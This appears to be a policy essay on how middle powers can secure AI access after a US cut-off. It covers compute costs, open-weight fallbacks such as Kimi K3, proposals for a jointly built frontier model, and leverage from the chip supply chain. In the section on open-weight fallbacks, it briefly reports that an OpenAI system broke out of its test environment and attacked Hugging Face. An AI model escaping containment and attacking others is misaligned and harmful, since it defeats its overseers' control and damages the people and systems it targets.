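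British plans do not close this gap. The government has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030, which averages about 1.8-fold growth a year over five years. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, probably more than the government's whole commitment.

The cost of staying at the frontier also compounds. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If a government paid $300 million for a competitive run in 2026, an equally competitive run in 2029 would cost about $4 billion at the slower rate and about $13 billion at the faster rate. Growth may slow as developers run short of power and capital, but a state that started late would still have to catch up first.

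The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, however, falls over time. Better algorithms halve the compute needed roughly every eight months, or about 23-fold over three years, and better chips reduce the cost further. A determined state can therefore afford to build a model that matches an older frontier model. Whether that is good enough depends on the task and on what the state's rivals and attackers are using.

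Running a model is much more manageable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. By chip count alone, Isambard-AI could run about 85 copies at once. Those copies might support many analysts and officials in an emergency, but they would not replace the commercial services British companies use every day. Researchers already need the machine for other work.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the UK is sensibly buying the ability to run, test and adapt models rather than trying to match the frontier. A £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI firms began in April 2026, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, planned for late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski judge the UK's remaining exposure to be "chiefly diplomatic rather than technical". This seems a little optimistic, because Britain would still need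 far more computing power to keep its economy supplied with AI after a long cut-off. But they are right that no British supercomputer can guarantee access to American models.

### How good the open-weight fallback is

A government that runs a model domestically will usually have to use one that somebody else trained. In July 2026 the strongest open-weight candidate was Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot released it on 16 July and later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

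For general work, Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, rated it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June, but behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. By this measure, a company that lost access to Fable and switched to Kimi K3 would have gone back a few months at most. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and beat both newer American models at front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). It was much weaker at very hard mathematics. According to The Decoder, it got about 39% right on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90%.

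Kimi K3 was also well behind in hacking. The best official evidence is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the 32-step attack that it completed once in ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged step 28.5.

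The agencies also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns points for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such tasks, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

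These results probably overstate what a foreign customer would lose by switching to Kimi K3, because the American models ran without their usual safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results are also uncertain because the agencies based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone. Their simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company.

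The tests also measured offensive ability, while a government mostly wants a fallback for defence. Much defensive work, such as searching logs or deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model. When OpenAI's system broke out of its test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the defenders used open-weight models to fight it off, as The Decoder reported.

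The gap in cyber capability between open and closed models had been shrinking before Kimi K3. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, AISI warned that the smaller lag does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

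A fallback built on Chinese models also carries political risks. In July, the US was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and The Decoder reported that the US science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, or training its own model on their outputs. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against Chinese models in Washington. If the US restricted these models and pressed its allies to do the same, a country could lose both its American supplier and its Chinese fallback through US decisions.

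Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models, and the copies a country already had would gradually fall behind. Censorship is another concern. CAISI found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English, which matters more to Singapore than to Germany.

These risks are a reason to prepare the fallback properly rather than abandon it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights at home, keep enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching over. A government that uses Kimi K3 through a foreign cloud service has done none of this. Mistral's Large 4 would give European governments a non-Chinese option, but they would probably still run it on American chips.

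### What South Korea, Japan and India are building

Some governments also pay for models of their own. South Korea's Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, which gives public support to competing domestic consortia, is the most direct attempt to produce competitive general-purpose models. According to the country's science ministry, Epoch AI added four Korean models from the first half of 2026 to its list of notable models. South Korea is also a leading producer of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, so it has a stronger position in hardware than most middle powers.

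In Japan, the public research-funding agency NEDO selected the robotics venture Noetra, whose models are meant for factories, transport, hospitals and energy systems. Brookings reports that Noetra plans a multimodal model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Japanese manufacturers have decades of factory data that American chatbot companies lack, and a shared model can learn from this data without the raw files leaving the plant. But Noetra's planned cluster uses Nvidia chips, so the US could restrict its expansion.

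India prioritizes wide use of AI over matching the frontier. Chatham House puts India's sovereign AI strategy at $1.25 billion and says it emphasizes homegrown models and access outside the major cities. The government supports Sarvam, whose models are trained on Indian languages and are already used in health and education. India also has a supercomputer with Emirati funding and American chips, which adds capacity but relies on two foreign partners.

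These programmes could fill gaps in language and industrial use, and they train people who can judge and adapt foreign models. But Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state outside the US and China, including the United Arab Emirates, is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. The UAE has put a reported $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and still relies on American chips.

### Four strategies and "modular sovereignty"

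Chatham House offers middle powers four strategies: specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share capabilities with other middle powers, or hedge between several suppliers.

A country that specialises tries to make something others cannot do without. The Netherlands is the standard example, because its company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. It is hard to choose the right niche and wait for it to pay off. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC has operated since 1987, and nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. A country also has to keep the companies it produces. Chatham House considers the sale of DeepMind to Google in 2014 a major strategic loss for Britain and recommends giving governments the power to block such takeovers. But it is far from clear that DeepMind would have stayed at the frontier without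 Google's money and computers.

Alignment can bring results much faster. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, and gained access to advanced models. It also had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. An aligned country is betting that its patron will remain willing to supply it. Chatham House sensibly advises governments to put in writing both the access guarantees and the conditions for suspending them. Such an agreement would make it more embarrassing for Washington to cut off access, but could not rule that out.

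Sharing means countries pool money, computing power, research or purchasing. The EU has gone furthest, with joint supercomputers and common AI rules. Sharing requires members to trust each other and keep their agreements, so Chatham House suggests it may be easier for smaller groups, such as the Nordic countries. Sharing does not by itself remove dependence on foreign providers, since EU members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.

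A government can hedge by buying from several foreign suppliers and building its own systems only where independence is essential. Chatham House's example is Japan, which uses American chips, cloud services and frontier models, works with domestic firms on infrastructure and invests in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging takes skilled staff and money, and buying from rival powers can make all of them suspicious. The suppliers may also share a dependency. A ministry that can switch between three models is well protected against losing one of them, but if all three run on Nvidia chips, it is still exposed to an American restriction on chips.

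Countries can combine these strategies, and most middle powers should probably start with hedging. Specialisation takes too long to help with the next cut-off, and a country that aligns without a fallback is in the same position as America's allies were in June.

Brookings' proposal, "modular sovereignty", combines parts of all four. A state would keep real choice at the layers that matter most to it and accept interdependence elsewhere. Countries would pool resources for work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and each would keep control of its own applications. Brookings recommends concentrating on industrial AI for settings such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care which country's law applies to the operator.

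This is more practical than trying to copy the whole American AI industry, but China is a formidable competitor in this area. It accounted for 54% of the world's industrial-robot installations in 2024 and had about 2 million robots in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Brookings concedes that middle powers cannot win on price and should sell where governments would refuse a Chinese supplier. That limits the market considerably. Modular sovereignty is also hard for a state to pursue alone, because much of the benefit comes from shared projects and from countries opening their public contracts to each other.

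### Four possible futures and what Japan could do in each

The best strategy also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, distinguish four scenarios by the speed of frontier progress and the size of the frontier premium. They define "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large premium. The names of the other three suggest this arrangement:

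| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

The two variables are linked. For example, if progress comes mainly from using more compute, it may be fast and also favour the country with the most chips. The premium also differs between tasks. In July 2026 it was small for web programming and large for writing exploits, so a country's manufacturers and its cyber agency could be in different scenarios.

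Japan is a useful test case because it has strong industries, a national model programme and a place in the chip supply chain. The strategies below for the three scenarios other than Chokepoint World are inferences from the two variables.

If, as in Adopt for Advantage, cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones and do not go out of date quickly, Japan should spend most of its money on using AI well. Leicht and Ball consider adoption the race that middle powers can win, and the Tony Blair Institute similarly argues that most of the value will come from deploying and adapting models. Noetra's robotics work could still be worthwhile, because general-purpose models lack its factory data, but a Japanese rival to ChatGPT would be harder to justify.

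In Transform or Die, good models are still available to everyone, including Japan's competitors and anyone who wants to attack its computers, but they improve very fast. Japan would have to change working practices, retrain people and repair insecure software more quickly than its companies and ministries are used to. Noetra's 2028 and 2030 targets would look late, and it would probably do better to adapt each new open-weight model as it appeared than to finish a long programme designed around today's technology.

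Tiered Access would make Japan's relationship with Washington more important, because the best models would be clearly better than the alternatives and the US could decide which countries got them. But because progress would be slow, Japan would have time to negotiate a written guarantee, and its own models would have a fair chance of narrowing the gap. Building national models makes the most sense in this scenario.

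Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for Japan. In Carnegie's account, American laboratories learn to prevent distillation and protect their technical secrets, while their models gain cyber and military capabilities far beyond those of Mythos. Washington then has strong reasons to restrict access and few foreign competitors to worry about. The open-weight models Japan could use instead would fall further behind every month, and adopting AI faster would make the country more dependent on models it might lose access to.

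Carnegie advises some countries in this scenario to hold a position in the supply chain that makes the US reluctant to cut them off. Japan has a better chance of this than most, because American technology companies need Japanese chip materials and production equipment. Carnegie thinks such leverage is useful in almost every scenario, so Japan has good reason to invest in it before knowing which scenario will occur. Building its own frontier model would be much harder. Noetra's planned cluster has about 27,500 chips, just over a quarter of the 100,000 in a typical frontier cluster of 2026, and Japan would have to replace it with a much larger one within a year or two.

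## Building a shared frontier model

If no middle power can stay at the frontier on its own, several could try to build a frontier model together. The idea predates the June 2026 directive. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) called for Europe, Canada, Japan and others to copy the European aircraft maker, and *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) made a similar case two months later for what it called "bridge powers". The directive made the idea look more urgent, and within days Anton Leicht published the most detailed version so far.

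### The argument for pooling

The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier capability is essential to a country's economy and security.
2. Access to foreign frontier models is unreliable.
3. No middle power can pay for a frontier developer alone.
4. Several middle powers together can pay for one.
5. They can govern the result jointly.

How much a country needs the very best models depends on how close competition becomes. In an essay from early 2026, Leicht argued that a company or an army with a slightly weaker model could lose to a rival with a better one, much as trading firms already lose to competitors whose computers are microseconds faster. But in most of the economy, small leads matter less than they do in high-speed trading. If an American model discovers a better battery material four months before a European one does, the delay hardly matters when a factory needs two years to start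 production. Leicht accepted this as a realistic near-term picture in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, though he expects small leads to compound as research and manufacturing speed up. For now, the case for needing the best models is much stronger in cyber defence than in office work.

The June directive is good evidence that access to foreign models is unreliable. However, a joint project would also rely on the United States, because it would need millions of Nvidia chips. If Washington cannot be relied on to supply models, it may not supply the chips to build a rival to them either. Members would keep any chips they had already received, so the project would make them more secure, but only if it got its chips before Washington objected.

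Strictly speaking, a middle power could pay for a frontier model alone. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and Germany created a €500 billion special fund for infrastructure in 2025. A better reason than cost for pooling is that a single state would have to face American pressure without partners. Another objection to the cost argument is that Chinese developers have reported final training runs costing only a few million dollars. Leicht answers that these figures leave out most of the computing a developer needs, including failed experiments, the later stages of training, and the coding agents that help its researchers.

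Several states could afford the project on paper. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so the project's $125 billion a year would be about 0.5% of their output. They would have to buy most of the computing power new. The *Blueprint* estimated that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the US had the equivalent of 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the US. Leicht's project would need about 3 million newer chips, which at 16-bit precision would have nearly a hundred times the computing power of the non-US G7 countries' chips.

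Finance ministers would have good reasons to refuse, because the project would have no obvious customers at first, its product would be dated within months, and the spending would continue after four years. Leicht doubted in the interview that any treasury would happily buy a share. He also expected the price to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay, which would have taken it to about $600 billion by December 2026.

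The weakest premise may be that members could govern the model together. They would have to agree on where to put the data centres, whether armed forces could use the model, and whether to release a version that is good at hacking. A small member could also exchange dependence on Washington for dependence on its partners. If France and Germany could outvote Portugal and restrict the model, Portuguese users would be safer only to the extent that Portugal trusted France and Germany more than the US. Most EU members probably do trust them more, but a member from outside the EU, such as Australia, might not.

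### Leicht's "moonshot"

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes what it would take to overcome these problems. Leicht's plan shares its basic idea with the earlier proposals. He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia and keep membership open to the UK, Japan and South Korea, though he thinks their ties to Washington make them unlikely to join reliably. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested starting with Canada and as much of Europe as was willing. He also compared the model to a warplane, which a government buys because it needs one, not because it expects a profit.

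The project would be organised like a private AI company, with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff. It would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and similar companies but not keep their structures, because Leicht thinks these companies' failure to reach the frontier has damaged their credibility with the best researchers. Each member state would appoint a "czar", a senior official of roughly ministerial rank, to explain the project and the government to each other. The czars would have expert staff but no role in technical decisions.

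Leicht prices the main items separately:

| Item | Estimated cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Foreign coding agents | $3 billion |

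The total is between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht says the computing figures could be far off, though he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude. At least one item is already out of date. He budgeted $25 billion to buy roughly half of the middle powers' AI sector, but by September investors valued Mistral alone at €21 billion, or about $25 billion.

The staff budget is so large because the project would have to hire people away from American laboratories and replace the shares they gave up. These researchers would bring knowledge of how frontier developers work, which Leicht calls a partly legal form of industrial espionage. He expects new hires to bring less of this knowledge as laboratories share less internally. A bolder idea that circulated in early 2026 was to move all of Anthropic to Europe. Leicht rejected it in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* because it treats a frontier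 developer as a group of engineers who can work anywhere, when the company also depends on enormous infrastructure.

If all went well, the project could deploy a frontier model within two years. Leicht expects the US to try to stop it during that time. Washington could block chip exports, put pressure on members over trade and security, or offer one of them data centres and export exemptions in return for leaving. American developers could refuse to supply coding agents. To discourage members from leaving, Leicht proposes that they irrevocably commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance.

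He also proposes a "coercion shield", in which the members would withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the US stopped chip sales, so that Nvidia would lobby Washington on their behalf. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. It would also use up leverage that might otherwise help middle powers bargain for access to American models.

Leicht offers the most detailed plan for a joint developer but concludes that "in the real world, none of this will happen," and invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea is hopeless. Timing is a particular problem because governments would find the project easiest to start while relations with Washington were good and Nvidia was free to sell to them, which is also when they would see the least need for it. Once the need was obvious, they might no longer be able to buy the chips.

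### What governments have funded so far

Canada, Germany and the EU have since funded several joint efforts, but none is a joint frontier developer. The closest is Cohere's combination with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, which the two announced in April 2026. They agreed terms on 16 September, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). The combined company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and employ more than 1,000 people. Schwarz Group, a German retail company that owns part of Aleph Alpha, pledged €500 million. Cohere is the larger company and is in effect buying Aleph Alpha, although both describe the deal as a merger. Cohere was still completing the purchase at the end of October, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (McLauchlan, 2026).

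On 29 October the Canadian government said it would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion (about US$1.2 billion). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) sets out the conditions. Canada will pay in stages, and Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030. The requirement to stay gives Canada some protection against losing Cohere as Britain lost DeepMind. But Cohere's other investors include Nvidia, and the sums are small for frontier AI. At Leicht's prices, C$1.7 billion would pay for about 13,000 chips and the data centres to hold them.

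Brookings expects capital spending by five American companies to exceed $700 billion in 2026, an average of more than $140 billion each. Canada's entire stake in Cohere equals about three days of that spending by one company. It would not quite cover one month of the $1.25 billion monthly rent that, according to Leicht, Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus. Potter (2026) reports in *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* that Cohere's whole funding round could reach C$7 billion, about 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would cost. A company of this size could still sell secure systems to governments and banks that care more about controlling their data than about having the best model.

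Canada and Germany are also funding LawZero, a non-profit that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million on 16 September. It is building "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm. Riehl (2026) reports that the money will pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada. Leicht considers LawZero a long shot as a route to the frontier, because if it found a better method, American developers with far more chips could probably exploit it faster. That matters less if the purpose is safety, because a monitoring system that American companies copied would reduce middle powers' exposure to accidents, even if it left them just as dependent on foreign AI.

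Canada has also joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating states buy and share supercomputers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, was already hoping for this in December 2025, when she said that Europe "can't be competitive alone" (Osman and Hemmadi, *Canada forges deals with Europe in search for new AI allies*, 2025). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) confirmed Canada's entry on 30 October. Canadian researchers and companies will be able to use JUPITER, a machine in Germany that can do about 10^18 high-precision operations a second and is among the world's ten most powerful. EuroHPC JU expects a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, in 2027 (*EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026).

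That ranking overstates Europe's position in AI, because it measures performance on scientific calculations and many companies do not enter their AI clusters. EuroHPC also divides its machines' time among many scientific and industrial projects. Leicht's plan would move government supercomputers from those users to the frontier project, which researchers would resist. Still, countries already buy expensive computers together through EuroHPC, and Canada's entry shows that a country outside Europe can join.

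The EU's seven planned gigafactories are much larger, with a target budget of €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion of this had been committed when the tender opened in July, and that the chips would still be American. The full €30 billion would equal about a quarter of the average American company's capital spending in 2026. At Leicht's prices, it would buy around 370,000 chips, spread over seven sites. That is an eighth of what he thinks a frontier project needs.

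Building gigafactories also doesn't settle who will train what on them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* proposes a focused effort to develop very reliable models, using the gigafactories' computing power and resources pooled with other countries. Without such an effort, European companies and researchers will probably use the sites for many separate projects, which could be good for the European economy but would not produce a shared frontier model.

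### Airbus, CERN and Gaia-X

Supporters of joint development usually cite Airbus or CERN, while sceptics can cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project. The three differed in what they were meant to produce and how firmly their members committed.

Airbus began when France and Germany concluded in the late 1960s that no European company could compete alone with American aircraft makers. Governments lent money to develop the planes and recovered it partly from sales, while companies in each country built different parts. The arrangement was often inefficient, but it had a definite product, and airlines wanted an alternative to Boeing. Leicht would copy the way Airbus was financed, with governments carrying the early risk and owning a valuable company if the project succeeded. Early Airbus planes relied on American engines, much as a joint AI developer would rely on American chips. General Electric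 willingly sold Airbus the engines, which supports Leicht's hope that Nvidia would be an ally.

The Airbus comparison is much less helpful on timing. Airbus delivered its first plane in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in annual deliveries until 2003. It had time to catch up because an airliner sells for decades. A model that took even five years to match today's frontier would be nearly worthless as a frontier model by then. Airlines also had few manufacturers to choose from, while a company that dislikes a joint European model can choose among several American and Chinese ones. Brookings suggests that middle powers could create demand through binding, reciprocal public procurement. That would help, although officials and hospitals would suffer if the model they had to buy was worse than the alternatives.

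CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better precedent for shared governance. Twelve European states founded it by treaty in 1954. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote in its council, so a small country has a say without paying as much as Germany. The treaty and the long-term budget have kept members committed to machines that take more than a decade to build. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models.

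But CERN publishes its results, and a particle collider has no military use or paying customers. CERN's members rarely have to decide who may use a dangerous discovery, and the US has no reason to sabotage their work. A frontier model with strong hacking capabilities would force coalition members to make that decision and would give the US a reason to interfere. If the coalition published the model's weights, criminals could use it, and Leicht points out that American developers would have only a few months to sell each new model before a free one undercut them. If the coalition kept the weights secret, it would need rules on access, security and military use that CERN has never needed. CERN's voting system might work for an AI safety laboratory, but it seems too slow for a company that has to release a new model every few months.

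Gaia-X, which Chatham House calls "troubled", shows how a joint project can fail without collapsing. The German and French governments promoted it from 2019 as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. It grew into an association with hundreds of members that wrote standards for sharing data and labelling cloud services, but it never became a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined, and Scaleway, a French cloud company that had helped to found it, left in 2021.

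Gaia-X had no large common budget, no single product and no management with the power to build one. Its members could also keep buying American services at no extra cost, so few had a strong reason to make it work. Leicht's plan avoids the structural problems with funding that members cannot withdraw and a company that has one job. But as long as American models are available, the members' own companies will still have good reasons to use them, and support for the project will probably fade. Gaia-X is a weaker guide to what would happen during a long cut-off, when a mediocre joint model might be the best one available.

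The three cases suggest that a project's organisation matters less than whether its members commit money early and still need the product when it is ready. EuroHPC does well by that standard, because researchers will use a supercomputer even if it is not the world's fastest. A joint frontier developer is much harder to justify, because nearly all its value depends on keeping up with the leading developers.

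### Importing frontier AI instead

Leicht would prefer middle powers to import frontier AI on better terms. He warns that national champions can fail slowly and expensively, because a government that has invested in one is tempted to keep waiting for results and to push domestic companies toward inferior products. He proposes "compute for access", in which a country would build data centres and let American developers use them. In return, the developers would guarantee capacity for its government and set terms on which its companies could buy access. He cites the UK-US technology agreement as a step towards this, although it had stalled by the time he wrote.

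Such deals could solve some ordinary problems with foreign suppliers. If a developer raised its prices, a country whose data centres and software worked with several models could switch to another. If computing power ran short and developers favoured American customers, a guaranteed share of capacity at home would help. Neither measure protects a country against a government order to cut it off. Leicht acknowledged this risk but called a cut-off a "nuclear option", because it would damage American credibility and ruin the exporting companies' business abroad. He argued that insuring against it completely would require so much peacetime spending that a country would be broke when the crisis came.

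A few months later, Washington stopped access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anyway, apparently without thinking much about its allies. Serious consequences deter a government only if its officials consider them. A data centre in Canada would not have kept the models running for Canadians, because the directive applied to foreign users wherever the servers were. Compute deals could still shorten a cut-off, since American companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby hard to end it. In June, access to Fable took nearly three weeks to return. Most businesses could survive a cut-off of that length, but a hospital under cyberattack might not.

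After the directive, Leicht still thought importing was the best option, though he admitted that it would not work in every scenario. A fallback model is useful in a temporary cutoff like the one in June 2026, when the US withdrew two models for weeks and then restored most access. Leicht suggested in his earlier essay that European allies could share Mistral as a joint reserve in case they lost access. In *The Moonshot*, however, he argues that a "fast follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, solves the wrong problem. If the US locks away the best models, a weaker one will not be enough, and if it does not, countries can simply import. This argument is harder to accept than his case for importing because it does not cover temporary cutoffs.

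A shared reserve of this kind seems the most sensible form of joint development for now. It would give members a common open-weight fallback, which each would otherwise have to prepare alone. They could start with Mistral, Cohere and the computers they already own, at a small fraction of the cost of the moonshot. They would still have to import the best cyber capabilities.

The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises *The Moonshot* but worries that its enormous price could become an excuse for doing nothing. guywj suggests that middle powers instead pool their leverage to win access to American models, rather than pool money to replace them. That would be far cheaper, but it would only work if they have something that Washington or the American companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

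## What middle powers can offer or withhold

A country that sells something American AI companies want has leverage only if the American side needs it, cannot soon replace it, and believes the country's government would withhold it. Americans like Italian suits but do not need them. An AI company needs electricity, but if Sweden refused to supply it, the company could build its data centers in Texas. Chipmakers need Dutch machines and cannot replace them, but few people in Washington expect the Dutch government to withhold them from an ally.

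A government can also offer an asset instead of threatening to withhold it, but a promise can be as hard to make credible as a threat. If a country promises a data centre in eighteen months but usually takes four years to build one, its offer gives it little bargaining power.

### Chipmaking machines, memory and materials

Middle powers' strongest assets are in the supply chain for AI chips. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and roughly 90% of the whole market for chip-printing machines, according to the investor site Rallies (*ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*). ASML's *Strategic report* gives net sales of €32.7 billion for 2025 and a backlog of €38.8 billion, or about fourteen months of sales. A rival is unlikely to replace ASML within a few years because it would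 have to match both the technology and the network of 5,100 suppliers.

It is much less clear that the Dutch government would withhold ASML's EUV machines from an ally. It has used this leverage mainly to keep the machines out of China, which it has done since 2019, largely because the United States asked it to.

South Korea dominates high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and feed it data. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, according to SamMobile (2026), citing Counterpoint Research. The main alternative, the American company Micron, could not quickly replace South Korea's share, but market shares can shift fast among companies that already have factories. Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory was only 15% a year earlier. In ordinary memory (DRAM), China's CXMT grew from 4% to 10% of the market over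 the same period, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

These chips did not protect South Korea from the cut-off in June 2026. According to a Wired report cited by host Tom Reed in the 80,000 Hours interview with Leicht, one reason for the US directive was that Anthropic had given access to Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that US officials said had ties to China. SK Telecom belongs to the same group as SK Hynix, the world's largest supplier of AI memory. Yet Washington had no reason to fear for its memory supply, because Seoul had never suggested that this supply might depend on South Korea's access to US AI models.

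South Korea would also lose revenue if it carried out a threat to interrupt DRAM exports. Counterpoint Research found that the DRAM market had grown by 385% in a year. The government would need a very good reason to interrupt exports during such a boom, especially with American troops defending the country.

Japan's position is less visible because it is spread across many smaller products. Japanese companies make roughly nine-tenths of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats a silicon wafer before printing, and about half the wafers. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist on EUV production lines. Chip factories use up photoresist continuously and can store it only for months, so a photoresist shortage would affect them much sooner than a missing machine would.

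In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring individual licences to export photoresist and two other chipmaking materials there. Korean chip factories kept running. Their owners found other suppliers of hydrogen fluoride, one of the three materials, and Japanese producers lost much of their Korean business. Advanced photoresist was harder to replace, although Korean buyers obtained some from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. The episode suggests that using a chokepoint weakens it, because customers then invest in alternatives.

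### Markets, data, sites and people

The EU's usual source of leverage is its market of about 450 million people. American developers want those customers, but Leicht thinks the size of the European economy has recently become less effective at getting technology companies to accept costly rules. A developer that leaves Europe can also limit its losses when computing power is scarce by selling the same capacity to Americans. If many countries restricted sales together, developers would find it harder to replace the lost customers. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht says the American and Chinese home markets might still be large enough to sustain progress, but investors would be less ambitious.

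EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work. Directing 1% of that to AI would create €20 billion of annual demand, nearly seven times Mistral's latest funding round. But most of the €2 trillion pays for things like roads, medicines and school meals, and more than 250,000 separate authorities spend it. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far the EU can favour its own suppliers, with exceptions for security. As a threat to American developers, procurement has the same weakness as the consumer market, because a hospital that stops buying American AI needs a replacement. Procurement is more useful for creating demand for European or Canadian suppliers, as Brookings suggests. In time, that would make a threat to stop buying American AI more believable.

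European ministers are keener on industrial data. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, said that Germany "probably won't win the race" in large language models but is very well placed in AI for factories and machines (*Reiche sees industrial AI as offering competitive advantage*, 2026). *Can Europe's industrial legacy give it an AI advantage?* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that Siemens is making a similar bet. American developers need this kind of data because the public internet contains little about how a particular machine tool wears out. But a manufacturer can withhold data only until the other side has a copy. Once it hands over twenty years of records, it can no longer use them as leverage. A continuing supply of new measurements gives it a stronger negotiating position, as long as it can stop the supply.

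Energy and data-centre sites are valuable to developers that are short of computing power and face local opposition at home. Leicht's compute-for-access deals rely on this. He told 80,000 Hours that a gigawatt within one or two years would probably win the same commercial access that American customers have. He would rather negotiate with the developer than with the US government, which might go back on a deal over an unrelated dispute. However, sites are easier to replace than anything in the chip supply chain. OpenAI pulled back from planned projects in Britain and Norway, and governments from the Gulf to Canada are competing for the same investment. The host's bargaining position improves after construction, when the company has billions of dollars of equipment in the country.

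Talent is different because democratic governments cannot order researchers to come home. Many leading researchers come from Canada, France and the UK, and American companies would suffer if these researchers left. But their home governments can only offer them better jobs, and few employers outside the US can match the pay or the computing power.

The UK's skill in evaluating models is also mostly something to offer rather than withhold. Developers benefit when AISI finds a flaw before criminals do, and another government might take years to build a comparable team. But the US has its own testers at CAISI, and Britain would be reluctant to stop looking for dangerous flaws in models that its own citizens use. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties that check whether states are keeping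 an agreement on AI. They would be harder to replace in that role, since the US could hardly be the neutral party in its own agreement with China. The role would exist only if states reached an agreement.

### What the United States could withhold in return

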